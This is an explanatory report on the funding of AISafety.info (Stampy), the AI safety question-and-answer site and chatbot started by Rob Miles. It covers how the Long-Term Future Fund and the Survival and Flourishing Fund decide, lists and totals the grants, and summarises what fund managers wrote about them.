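# Grants to AISafety.info (Stampy), the AI safety FAQ started by Rob Miles

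## What AISafety.info is and how its funders decide

AISafety.info (Stampy) is a free question-and-answer website about existential risk from artificial intelligence, the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or another permanent disaster. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety, started it. Volunteers and a few paid editors write and maintain it, and several charitable funders have paid for parts of the work. Two that come up repeatedly are the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). LTFF pooled donations and made small grants until it closed in August 2026. SFF recommends grants, and wealthy funders, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, then pay them. The two funds make decisions differently, and the dollar figures in their tables don't mean the same thing.

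### The site and its chatbot

The project began in 2020 as a bot on the Discord server where Miles's YouTube audience gathered, and a website followed. Some people told the team that a cartoonish robot would put off serious readers, so the team built a plainer version called Alignment.Wiki before settling on the present address. The slides *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023) list what existed by April 2023: the Discord bot, an FAQ whose answers were stored in Google Docs, and a semantic search, which matches questions by meaning rather than exact words. The team was still planning a chatbot. The slides also mention a $5,000 bounty for a conversational agent that would take people through the usual bad arguments about alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend).

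Later in 2023 the team asked readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion boards where many people in AI safety write, to criticise the site. *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch* reported 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. The team wanted experts to find the mistakes before Miles sent his YouTube audience there. It aimed to build a single resource for everybody, including newcomers who need the basic concepts, sceptics with objections, and people who want to move into research.

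A commenter read the "New to AI Safety" section as someone with no background would, and got stuck on its opening claim that AI systems were growing "increasingly capable" because it didn't say what they were capable of. The team accepted the point and explained that a text for all audiences either leaves gaps in the argument or gets too long to serve as an overview.

By 2026 the home page had become much blunter. A copy from 20 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, opens with the statement that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction. Four short arguments follow: AI is advancing fast, it may pursue goals, it can win a conflict against humans, and experts are highly concerned. The page then has a box for questions to the chatbot, advanced sections on alignment research and AI governance, and a donation link. The older FAQ is still on the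 site. According to a newer series of introductory articles on AISafety.info, the site has more than 300 other articles.

The chatbot, which inherited the name Stampy, uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes answers from documents that software retrieves. As the team explained when AISafety.info launched the prototype, software collects papers, books and blog posts from a curated alignment dataset and cuts them into chunks of fixed size. An OpenAI model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the embeddings. When a visitor types a question, the software retrieves the chunks closest to it in meaning and puts them in a prompt with instructions about citation. The language model then writes an answer with links to the originals. The prototype had three modes for readers of different levels, all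 drawing on the same chunks, and it showed hand-written definitions when the reader hovered over jargon.

The model can still make things up. The links only help readers catch it, and the team still asks visitors to the 2026 home page to verify the chatbot's sources. The prototype always generated its first answer and then suggested human-written pages as follow-ups. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot now gives a human-written answer where one exists and generates text only when it finds no match. Because the chatbot depends on these human-written answers, a grant for editors improves both.

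### Why a volunteer project needs money

Volunteers built the website, and this showed at its soft launch. The team admitted that the front end needed a redesign and was still looking for someone to lead it. A commenter complained that opening several answers cluttered the page, with no easy way back. All the team's plans, from further editing to the finished chatbot, depended on "available funding and volunteer time". Funding pays for months of steady work, which is hard to get from volunteers who help when they can. It also covers costs that volunteer work can't, such as the commercial services the chatbot prototype used for its embeddings and database.

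In a comment under *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the team reported that it had received funding for its writing fellowships, but that a larger request for the developer team had not succeeded.

AISafety.info has no charity of its own, so it uses a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project. Its sponsor is Ashgro Inc, a public charity incorporated in Delaware. Under its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires nonprofit applicants to have charity status or a host that has it, and it will not recommend money to an individual without a sponsor.

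In 2024, Ashgro also received SFF-recommended money for Apart Research, Timaeus and Decode Research, so a payment to Ashgro counts as a grant to AISafety.info only if the stated purpose names the site.

### How LTFF decided

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023, describes how the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) evaluated applications. Each application went to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above the funding bar.

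LTFF's funding bar depended on its income. The bar was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August 2023, when applications were up and donations were down. LTFF evened out its spending over months but generally not over years, so six months of low income led directly to a higher bar. LTFF would have funded an application with an average score of 2.6 in the spring of 2023 but rejected it in August, so a rejection is weak evidence about a project unless one also knows the date.

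To show donors what their money would buy, the managers made up a list of typical projects for different levels of fundraising. The project most like AISafety.info was a $15,000 grant for a team of translators and editors to translate a popular series of essays on AI and the future into Spanish. It appeared only at the level of $5 million for six months, which corresponded to the old bar of 2.5. LTFF would pay for explaining the subject to the public, but this example was closer to the margin of what it would fund than to the core.

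The scores were also less precise than their decimals suggest. Managers mostly tried to judge whether a grant would meet the bar for funding, and they scored less carefully when the answer was obvious. In a discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) guessed that managers made explicit numerical estimates for 5–20% of grants. That's understandable, since the fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and approved 263 of them, at an average of $34,600. An LTFF approval therefore usually reflects the judgment of a few informed people, without a calculation of value per dollar.

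The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) no longer takes applications. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons: the managers had other work they thought more valuable, many more funders now make grants in AI safety, and some of the grants they liked best created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity they worked within. Some of the managers planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes almost the same method as LTFF's, with a funding bar likely to fall between 2.5 and 3.

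EA Funds, the organisation that ran LTFF, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and started with about $1 million. Its scope includes field-building, which seems to cover a site like AISafety.info. However, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* offers early-stage grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects. A redesigned chatbot might qualify, but another year of updating old answers seems less likely to.

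### How the S-Process works

Most of LTFF's leftover money was to go through a new platform, Lightcone Commons, that runs on SFF's method, the S-Process ("S" for simulation). Here several evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, state how much value each further dollar to an applicant would have, and software turns their statements into amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round with twelve evaluators. In outline:

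1. Each evaluator draws a curve for an application. The first $10,000 may be very valuable, the tenth much less so.
2. The evaluators discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which express how much he wants to defer to each of them.
4. The software simulates many ways of delegating the money and works out an amount for each applicant.
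5. The funder can make final changes before SFF publishes the list.

In a hypothetical example, one applicant asks for money, and two evaluators, A and B, rate the value of the next dollar in points.

| Already given to the applicant | Next dollar, according to A | Next dollar, according to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| $10,000 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| $40,000 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| $50,000 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

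Suppose the funder gives A and B equal budgets, and each can find other projects where a dollar is worth 6 points. A gives the applicant $40,000, the point at which the next dollar is worth no more than 6 points. B gives nothing, so the recommendation is $40,000. If they had to act on the average of their valuations, the applicant would receive only $10,000. If the funder trusted A more and gave A a budget large enough to reach projects worth 5 points a dollar, the applicant would get $50,000 without anyone having changed their mind about it.

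SFF designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, whereas under LTFF's averaging, one lukewarm evaluator could pull an application below the funding threshold. SFF's 2024 round did include some averaging, through a simulated evaluator whose curves were the mean of all the real evaluators' curves. AISafety.info's share of the simulated evaluator's money was about eight times its share of the main group's. This suggests that many evaluators mildly liked the project but none strongly favoured it, though the published table isn't enough to confirm this.

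Because the software keeps the curves, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can also rerun a round with a different budget. As a guide for other donors, its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows what applicants would have received if there had been another $5 million or $15 million to give.

### Speculation grants, matching pledges and actual payment

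A full round takes six to eight months, too long for a small project about to run out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) therefore also offers speculation grants, which are fast grants made by individuals who each have a budget. According to SFF's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people had these budgets in February 2025, totaling about $20 million, all of it from Tallinn. SFF tops up each person's budget according to how highly the next round's evaluators rate the grants that person made, which gives them a reason to choose well. A speculation grant also guarantees an application a place in the round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

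The grant counts as an advance on the round's recommendation. A project that has already received $50,000 gets another $30,000 if the round recommends $80,000, but keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more if the round recommends $30,000. In 2024, AISafety.info had an advance of $60,000 and a recommendation of $47,000, so the $47,000 was not additional money.

Lightspeed Grants, a separate funding programme that made the site an offer in 2023, can cause similar confusion because the same sum can appear under both its name and that of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Lightspeed let SFF's speculators spend their budgets on Lightspeed applicants, and the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* includes $9.62 million of Lightspeed's grants in SFF's total for the second half of that year.

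Matching pledges, which the funder pays only if the recipient raises money from others, began in 2025. The applicant proposes a matching rate, a target and an unconditional sum. The software gives extra weight to applicants who accept matching, because their grants should draw in outside donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an organisation that asks for $35,000 outright and the rest as a match. A recommendation of $100,000 would then be split into a $35,000 grant and a $65,000 pledge.

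A project can easily receive less than the full pledge. Donations that trace back to the round's own funders don't count towards the match, and neither do donations that arrive after the deadline. SFF also sets a minimum payout of $10,000 in matching funds per quarter, so at a one-to-one rate a project must raise $10,000 in a quarter to claim any matching funds for that quarter. A website with a donate button may find this harder than an organisation with a fundraising team would.

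Even an unconditional SFF recommendation doesn't guarantee a grant. Tallinn pays the grants, and SFF warns that some on its lists might not happen if they prove too difficult or time-consuming for him to finalise. SFF also calls its matching pledges non-binding. Payment also takes time. For the main 2026 round, applications closed in April, SFF expected to announce its recommendations in September, and payment was to follow by the end of the year. Speculation grants on record are more likely to have been paid, since most recipients have the money within a month of approval.

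## Which grants are on record and what they add up to

Direct grants, which name AISafety.info or its fellowship as their purpose, come to about $323,000, or about $545,000 with a matching pledge and two awards that the funder may never have paid. Shared grants, which cover the site among other work, come to another $462,000 at most, and nobody has published how much of that the site received. Half of the $323,000 dates from autumn 2026, so it is very unlikely to have paid for anything visitors see today.

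### The grants one by one

Three grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the grants LTFF made public for the sixteen months from January 2022. Only one of the listed grants mentions Miles or the site. That grant, decided in March 2023, was $54,962 for additional fellows in the Distillation Fellowship, the site's paid three-month programme for people who write and edit its answers. It was well above LTFF's average grant at the time.

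*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger grants without giving the month of either. Miles received $121,575 for a year of communications work, which included YouTube videos, podcast appearances and the FAQ. Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a nonprofit that builds and maintains AI safety websites and has helped run AISafety.info, received $99,330. Both grants went through Ashgro, AISafety.info's fiscal sponsor.

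LTFF's support for Miles started earlier. Zhang and colleagues call the fund his first significant funder, and the fellowship grant is the only public grant to him from 2022 or early 2023, so the earlier support presumably dates from 2021 or before. It isn't in the table below because nothing connects it to the site.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps a single list of the recommendations it has made since 2019. AISafety.info first appears in 2024, with a $60,000 recommendation. It has no entry in 2025, when AED got $91,000. SFF lists only successful applicants, so the list doesn't show whether the site applied that year. AISafety.info has two entries in 2026, and Tallinn shares the cost of both with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AED also has a 2026 award, under the name of another website, AISafety.com.

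The team reported one more grant in 2023, when it asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. In *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the team wrote that it had received around $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens (SHfHS), a small funder of work on existential risk, and $54,000 from LTFF, both for writing fellowships. The LTFF figure matches the fund's own.

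| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2023 | SHfHS | AISafety.info | about $46,000 | Writing fellowships | Direct |
| March 2023 | LTFF | Rob Miles | $54,962 | More fellows for the Distillation Fellowship | Direct |
| Second half of 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | "Stampy's AI Safety Info" | $99,000 | None given; by the team's account, $75,000 was for a fellowship | Direct, payment unconfirmed |
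| Second half of 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | "Miles AI Safety Info" | $97,000 | None given | Direct by its name, payment unconfirmed |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | LTFF | Rob Miles | $121,575 | Stipend, contractors and other expenses for communications and outreach | Shared |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | LTFF | AED | $99,330 | Stipends, web domains and other expenses for AI safety websites | Shared |
| 2024 | SFF (Tallinn) | AISafety.info | $60,000 | General support | Direct |
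| 2025 | SFF (Tallinn) | AED | $91,000 | General support | Shared |
| 2026 | SFF (Tallinn and Moskovitz) | AISafety.info | $17,000 and $13,000 | General support | Direct |
| 2026 | SFF (Tallinn and Moskovitz) | AISafety.info | $64,000 and $68,000, plus a $26,000 matching pledge | General support | Direct |
| 2026 | SFF (Tallinn and Moskovitz) | AED, listed as AISafety.com | $29,000 and $121,000 | General support of AED | Shared, if the site gets any of it |

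### The applications of 2023

When the team wrote its Manifund request, Lightspeed Grants had offered it a $75,000 speculation grant for another fellowship but had not accepted its larger request for developers. Later that year, Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published Lightspeed's awards in the same table as its own, including $99,000 for "Stampy's AI Safety Info". Lightspeed divided its awards into two tranches. The first tranche of this award was $75,000, almost certainly the offer the team described, leaving $24,000 for the second.

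The other award, $97,000 to "Miles AI Safety Info", falls entirely in the second tranche. It may have come from the developers' application, accepted after all, or from a separate request by Miles, possibly for some of the same work LTFF was paying him to do.

It's unclear whether Lightspeed paid either award. SFF's table refers to a future Lightspeed announcement instead of naming a receiving charity and a purpose. Neither award is on SFF's main list, but that is weak evidence that they weren't paid, because the list omits dozens of Lightspeed awards, including every one that had no named charity at the time. The first $75,000 seems the most likely to have arrived, since both the team and SFF reported it, while the only source for the $97,000 is one line in a table.

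The team had also recently applied to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Moskovitz. The result of that application and the amount Manifund's donors gave are unknown, so both count as zero in the totals below. According to the team's Manifund request, donations would go first to more fellowships, and with larger sums the team might also hire developers and a chief executive to direct them.

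### Why the site has two rows in 2026

SFF does not explain why there are two rows. They have the same receiving charity and purpose, and no other applicant in the 2026 round has a pair like this. When SFF funds two projects at one institution, it usually adds each project's name in brackets, as it did for two awards to the University of California, Berkeley, that year.

An accidental duplicate is unlikely, because the amounts differ and only one row includes a matching pledge. Separate groups of evaluators probably don't explain the two rows either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with three such groups, called tracks, yet no applicant has two identical rows for that year. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes three new themed rounds that ran beside the main one, on climate change,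 animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, but an FAQ about AI risk would be an odd fit for any of them.

The smaller row could be a speculation grant that SFF already counted in the larger one, in which case the total would be only $132,000. That seems unlikely, because Tallinn was the only funder of speculation grants as of early 2025, and $13,000 of the smaller row appears to have come from Moskovitz.

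The best guess is therefore that the two 2026 rows come from separate applications. Lightspeed made two awards under nearly identical names in 2023, so the people around the site have probably applied twice before. SFF's list for the first round of 2023 also has two rows for general support of the research organisation FAR AI, one of $2,028,000 and one of $1,063,000. If the 2026 applications were separate, the rows add up to $162,000, or $188,000 with the match. If SFF lists the amounts in the same order as the funders' names, Tallinn and Moskovitz contribute $81,000 each before the match.

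### The totals

The direct total depends on which of the less certain awards are counted. The table below starts with the money the team said it had received, then adds the other awards, ending with the two from Lightspeed. Figures are rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Award | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| SHfHS and LTFF fellowship grants | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| SFF 2024 | $60,000 | $161,000 |
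| SFF 2026, larger row | $132,000 | $293,000 |
| SFF 2026, smaller row | $30,000 | $323,000 |
| SFF 2026, matching pledge | $26,000 | $349,000 |
| Lightspeed, "Stampy's AI Safety Info" | $99,000 | $448,000 |
| Lightspeed, "Miles AI Safety Info" | $97,000 | $545,000 |

Any assessment of what the site has achieved so far should exclude the 2026 awards. Up to the end of 2025, the site had $161,000 in direct grants, or $357,000 if Lightspeed paid everything. That averages roughly $54,000 to $119,000 a year from 2023 to 2025.

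These grants were also small relative to the funders' overall giving. SFF's $60,000 grant in 2024 was about 0.3% of the $19.86 million it expected to distribute in that round, and the fellowship grant was about 0.4% of what LTFF recommended over the sixteen-month period that included it.

The four shared grants total $461,905. The most doubtful is AED's $150,000 from 2026, because SFF funded AISafety.info separately in the same round and listed AED's award under a different website. AISafety.info may get none of that money, and without it the shared total is about $312,000.

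Adding the shared grants to the direct ones would greatly overstate what the site received, because Miles's grant also covered his videos and AED was involved in about fifteen projects. LTFF broke both grants down by type of expense but didn't give a figure for AISafety.info.

### The same donors behind several funders

The site's funding is less diverse than it looks in the table. Tallinn financed SFF's awards to the site, together with Moskovitz in 2026, and accounts for $141,000 of the $323,000, or 44%. SFF also attributes both Lightspeed awards to him. With those and the match included, he accounts for $363,000 of $545,000, or two thirds.

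Some of Tallinn's money also went through LTFF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists two grants from him to LTFF in 2021, of $675,000 and $1,417,000, and one of $692,000 in the second half of 2023. The 2023 grant combines $564,000 from SFF's own process with the second tranche of a Lightspeed award. Including the first tranche, he gave LTFF about $762,000 in that half-year, equal to 14% of what LTFF paid out in the eleven months to March 2024, the period in which it funded Miles and AED.

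Moskovitz probably funded the site indirectly before 2026, through Open Philanthropy and LTFF. Bergal and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's share of LTFF's funding in 2022 at about 45%, and LTFF approved the fellowship grant in March 2023. Individual dollars can't be traced through a pooled fund, but much of the money LTFF was spending around then clearly came from Open Philanthropy. LTFF began to distance itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023, partly to make both funders and grantees more independent.

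The people who made the decisions overlapped as well. Lightcone Infrastructure ran Lightspeed Grants, and its head, Oliver Habryka, was also one of LTFF's fund managers. According to Lightcone Commons, the organisation's newer grantmaking platform, Lightcone helped develop the software that both SFF and Lightspeed used. SFF and Lightspeed had different evaluators in 2023, but SFF decided its amounts after Lightspeed did, to avoid giving too much to anyone who had applied to both. This could be why the site got nothing from SFF's own process that year.

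Approvals from LTFF, Lightspeed and SFF are therefore weaker evidence than approvals from three independent funders would be. The site's funding is also less secure than a list of four or five funders suggests, because if Tallinn changed his mind, it could affect most of them at once.

### What the lists leave out

LTFF allows recipients to stay out of its public reports. In the period ending in April 2023, 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million did so, as did 13 who received about $530,000 in the next eleven months. Other grants are listed without a name, such as $32,568 in February 2022 for "AI safety field-building". A hidden LTFF grant to AISafety.info from before the Manifund request is unlikely, because the team volunteered its funding history in that request and mentioned only the $54,000. There is no similar check for later years.

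The amount paid can also differ from the amount approved. When LTFF reported on the eleven months to March 2024, it had paid out $5.36 million of the $6.29 million it had recommended, or 85%. The gap may be wider at SFF, since its main list includes only recommendations. The $60,000 from 2024 is more likely than most entries to have been paid because it began as a speculation grant.

These lists don't include gifts from individual readers through the site's donation link, or grants to others for work the site could use. In June 2022, for example, LTFF gave Jacques Thibodeau $22,000 for a project that included building a dataset for alignment research, the kind of material the Stampy chatbot searches.

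## What the fund managers wrote about the grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published its reasons for two of the grants on record, the shared ones to Miles and to Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED). Neither explanation gives much reason to fund AISafety.info itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published the amounts of its grants but not its reasons, although one of its evaluators later wrote about the project on his blog.

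Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF manager, wrote both explanations, and the managers who had investigated the grants reviewed what Zhang wrote. In the EA Forum version of the report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues highlight seven grants, two of which involve AISafety.info. They chose grants that seemed interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's work. They warn that these grants are probably unlike LTFF's average grant and certainly unlike its marginal ones, which only just clear the funding bar. Their choice of two AISafety.info grants is therefore weak evidence that the fund considered the site important.

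LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications in those eleven months, or 19.3%. It rejected 153 at first sight and accepted 23.7% of the rest. Bergal and colleagues reported an overall rate of 37.4% for the previous sixteen months. The funding bar peaked around September 2023 and was back to roughly its early 2023 level when the later report came out. Neither grant's month is known, so it's impossible to tell how high the bar was for either. The 19.3% isn't a good estimate of Miles's chances, since LTFF had funded him before and many of the other applicants were newcomers who wanted funding for a few months of study or research.

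### The grant to Rob Miles

Of the $121,575, $71,000 was a stipend for Miles and about $50,000 was for contractors and other expenses. The money supported the videos, podcasts and FAQ, an online community for newcomers, and help for researchers to communicate their work.

The case for the grant is mostly about the videos. Zhang thought they were very well made and faithful to the ideas they explained, and had the impression that many technical researchers were happy with how Miles presented their work. A typical video had 100,000 to 200,000 views, far fewer than the top technical channels get but more than almost any other outreach about technical AI safety.

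Miles's stipend was also well below what he could have earned elsewhere, and below the pay of other people who are good at both technical AI safety and communication. LTFF's managers often aimed for about 70% of what a grantee would earn in industry, and according to Bergal and colleagues they were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. By that rule, $71,000 would correspond to an industry salary of about $101,000. If Miles could have earned much more than that, the fund paid him less than 70% because he asked for less.

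One doubt was about Miles's output, because he had gone a year without a new video until he released a long one shortly before the report came out. Zhang thought the video was high quality and noted that Miles explains there why he had gone so long without one.

The other doubt was about Miles's work outside YouTube, which includes AISafety.info. Zhang thought this work was less successful than the channel and unlikely to be as valuable as the videos. But the grant's primary investigator thought the non-YouTube work was significantly more valuable than LTFF's marginal grants.

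The two doubts are worse together, because if Miles was making few videos, a large part of the grant probably paid for the work that Zhang valued less. The decision then depends heavily on the investigator's opinion of that work, and Zhang doesn't give the argument behind it. The opinion also covers all the non-YouTube work, so someone could hold it because they valued Miles's advice to researchers, even if they thought little of the FAQ.

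Zhang found the non-YouTube work, such as the advice to researchers, hard to assess because much of the evidence was private or scattered. That's fair for the advice, but much less so for a public website. Any manager could have read the answers on AISafety.info, and the team had already given a visitor count on Manifund in 2023. Zhang cites view counts for the videos but no figures for the site.

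### The grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development

AED's $99,330 consisted of $66,000 for stipends and about $33,000 for software, web domains and other expenses. The stipends were for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time workers for a year, or about $53,000 per full-time position. Bryce Robertson was already working full-time on AED's projects as a volunteer and wanted to move into a paid role.

This grant's primary investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers examined it in detail and weren't convinced that it met the funding bar.

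Oliver Habryka was excited about the grant, mainly because it would let AED's leaders continue their work. He wasn't particularly enthusiastic about any single project of theirs, but he had heard of many people who benefited from AED's help. He believed that good infrastructure work often consists of many small favours that are hard to document. His example was plex, a member of AED who had helped moderate Miles's Discord server. Habryka thought the server was valuable to the community and made Miles's videos more effective.

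This argument is plausible but hard to check, because if the most useful help leaves few traces, a funder can't easily tell a group that quietly helps many people from one that doesn't. Habryka had heard about such help from others, which is some evidence, though a manager with different acquaintances might have heard nothing. His argument is also about the people at AED, so it would hold even if AISafety.info were mediocre.

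Other points in favour were that AED's websites help people navigate AI safety and that its work had been surprisingly popular. But some managers worried that AED was spreading itself too thin over about fifteen projects. They also questioned the quality of its work, and feared that newcomers who saw it first might come away unimpressed with the whole field.

Zhang and colleagues don't identify the projects that caused this worry. AISafety.info is an obvious candidate because it introduces the subject to newcomers, but AED had other sites that they might find first. The managers voted on the grant, and it passed.

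### Funding what one manager is very keen on

LTFF's general policy was to lean towards funding a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral. The reasoning comes from hits-based giving, the idea that a few very large successes can make up for many failures. Zhang argues that one person's excitement is a better guide to those successes than consensus, which tends to favour grants that everyone accepts without much enthusiasm.

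The policy can work even though LTFF averaged its managers' scores. Suppose the bar is 2.9, the investigator gives a project 4.5, and two other managers give it 2.3 each. Neither of those two would fund it alone, but the average is 3.03, so the project passes. If one of the two instead thinks the project is harmful and scores it −1, the average drops to 1.93 and the project fails. These scores are invented because LTFF didn't publish the real ones.

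AED is the kind of applicant the policy should help. A manager who has seen its work firsthand may know things an application doesn't show, and a rule that required agreement would waste that knowledge. The possible loss also looks small, at $99,330 if the websites turned out to be useless.

But the worry about first impressions is that the websites could do harm. Someone who reads a poor explanation of AI risk and dismisses the subject may be harder to reach later, and the fund would probably never hear about it. A bad website puts off more people if it is popular, so the popularity that some managers cited as a reason to fund AED also makes its quality more important.

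The scores don't capture this well. A manager who merely suspects that a project might do harm could give it a 2 instead of a −1. In the example above, the average would then be 2.93, and the project would pass. The other managers would need to discuss the low score to learn that it came from a fear of harm and not a lack of interest. Another problem is that when several people estimate the value of the same project, the most enthusiastic one is the most likely to have overestimated it.

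In an online discussion that Zhang and colleagues link to, several LTFF managers told donors that they couldn't give strong assurances that the fund wouldn't support harmful work. Zhang, who was one of these managers, guessed that the group was more negative or uncertain than the fund's typical manager.

The worry seems weaker for the AED grant than it first sounds, because AED's websites already existed and a rejection wouldn't have taken them offline. Most of the money was for people to build and maintain the sites, which could just as well have improved a newcomer's first impression. The objection would have been much stronger against a grant to advertise them. Zhang also doesn't mention any evidence from newcomers. Funding AED was probably reasonable, but LTFF could have asked it to test its introductory pages on people new to the subject. That would have cost little and addressed the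 disagreement directly.

In its Manifund request, the AISafety.info team raised a different worry. It wrote that the site might convince readers that AI will be very powerful without convincing them that alignment is difficult, and that they might then make bad decisions. It also acknowledged that views common in the AI safety community could be wrong. Better editing would help with the managers' worry, but a well-written page could still mislead people in these ways, perhaps more effectively than a badly written one.

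### The fellowship grant

LTFF gave no reasons for the $54,962 it awarded in March 2023 for more fellows in the Distillation Fellowship. Bergal and colleagues explained only about fifteen of the 327 grants in their report, so the omission isn't a sign of low regard. The fellowship has one line in a table, which gives the purpose of the extra fellows as "improving our single-point-of-access to AI safety".

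The word "our" suggests that the applicant wrote that line. In the later report, Zhang and colleagues confirm that grantees usually write such descriptions and fund managers occasionally edit them. The line is therefore evidence of how the team saw its site, but it doesn't explain why LTFF funded it.

The date is more informative because the grant came after LTFF raised its bar in late 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the fund would have rejected 28% of its earlier 2022 grants under the new bar.

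A January 2023 grant to Daniel Filan gives some idea of how LTFF judged this kind of work. Filan received $23,544 to make twelve more episodes of a podcast about AI risk research. Asya Bergal, who then chaired the fund, had heard or read several episodes and thought Filan asked good questions. The application included survey data on how people rated the podcast against other resources, but Bergal didn't look at it closely because she was already inclined to fund the work. If the managers treated the fellowship the same way, they relied more on their own opinion of the site's answers than on data about its readers.

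### What SFF's amounts suggest

For 2024 and 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published how much each group of evaluators recommended. The main group had six evaluators. Two smaller groups, which focused on freedom and fairness, had three each.

| Source of the recommendation | AISafety.info, 2024 | AED, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | $20,000 | $86,000 |
| Freedom group | $4,000 | $5,000 |
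| Fairness group | $0 | $0 |
| Simulated average of all evaluators | $23,000 | $0 |
| Total | $47,000 | $91,000 |

Unlike AISafety.info, AED got nothing from the simulated average and nearly all its funding from the main group, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures for 2025. Most likely one or two evaluators in that group were very keen on AED and the rest weren't, a split much like the one among LTFF's managers.

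AISafety.info was one of seven projects, out of roughly eighty on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 list, whose speculation grant was larger than the round's recommendation. Whoever made the speculation grant evidently valued the project more highly than the round's evaluators did.

The size of a grant doesn't reliably show what funders thought of a project, because it also depends on how much the project asks for and what else is in the round. Funders who admire a small site could give it only $47,000 because it doesn't need more. The larger awards in 2026 don't show that opinions improved, because Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a funder by then.

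Mowshowitz (2024), one of the evaluators in the 2024 round, recommended "AI Safety Info (Robert Miles)" to donors with high confidence in *The Big Nonprofits Post*. He described its focus as making YouTube videos and didn't mention the FAQ. He called the videos "pretty great" and thought they were well worth what they cost to make, but warned that he wasn't their target audience and that donors should check whether they liked the cost per view.

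Mowshowitz was in the freedom group, which recommended only $4,000 for the project. This is consistent with his entry, which advised outside donors, because a project can be a good choice for a modest donation while ranking low in a $19 million round. He also wrote that evaluators had too little time to investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely on rules of thumb. A year later, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) repeated the entry almost unchanged. That post combines his findings from two rounds, so he probably did not evaluate the project again.

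His description also makes it less certain what SFF's money was for. He may have confused the site with Miles's channel, or the application may have covered both. If it covered both, some of the $60,000 could have gone to videos, and the $323,000 in direct grants would overstate what the FAQ received. The same uncertainty could apply to the two awards SFF listed under the site's name in 2026. One might be for Miles's own work, which would explain why there are two.

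## What the money paid for and how many people the site reached

The 2023 grants mostly paid people to write and edit answers, at $2,500 a month for full-time work. Later funding supported a small staff, which normally cost about $12,000 a month. The latest visitor counts are from 2023, when the site had 15,000 to 20,000 unique visitors a month.

### The Distillation Fellowship

AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people three months of paid work with Miles and each other. "Distillation" here means turning long or technical material into short explanations. The fellows would summarise key ideas from AI safety writing, link to the originals and improve existing answers. A roundup of new answers from AISafety.info includes both "What is AI alignment?" and a question about metaphilosophy.

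Applicants had to join Miles's Discord server, write or edit answers until 6 March 2023, and comment on each other's drafts. The team chose people partly for the quality of their answers and partly for how much they helped others, measured by the "stamps" users gave each other on Discord. Having applicants do some of the job is a better test than a CV, although it favours people with weeks of free time.

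For the second fellowship, from July to October 2023, AISafety.info selected fellows mainly through a three-day write-a-thon with $2,200 in prizes. It offered at least five places at the same pay. Another write-a-thon followed in October, which participants could use as a basis for applying to future fellowships. *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)* (leillustrations and Stampy, 2023) told participants they didn't need much technical knowledge, because some questions were for readers who had never heard of AI safety.

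At $2,500 a month, a three-month fellowship cost $7,500. LTFF's $54,962 would cover seven, with $2,462 left over, if all of it went to fellows. The grant may also have covered other costs, such as a fee for the fiscal sponsor.

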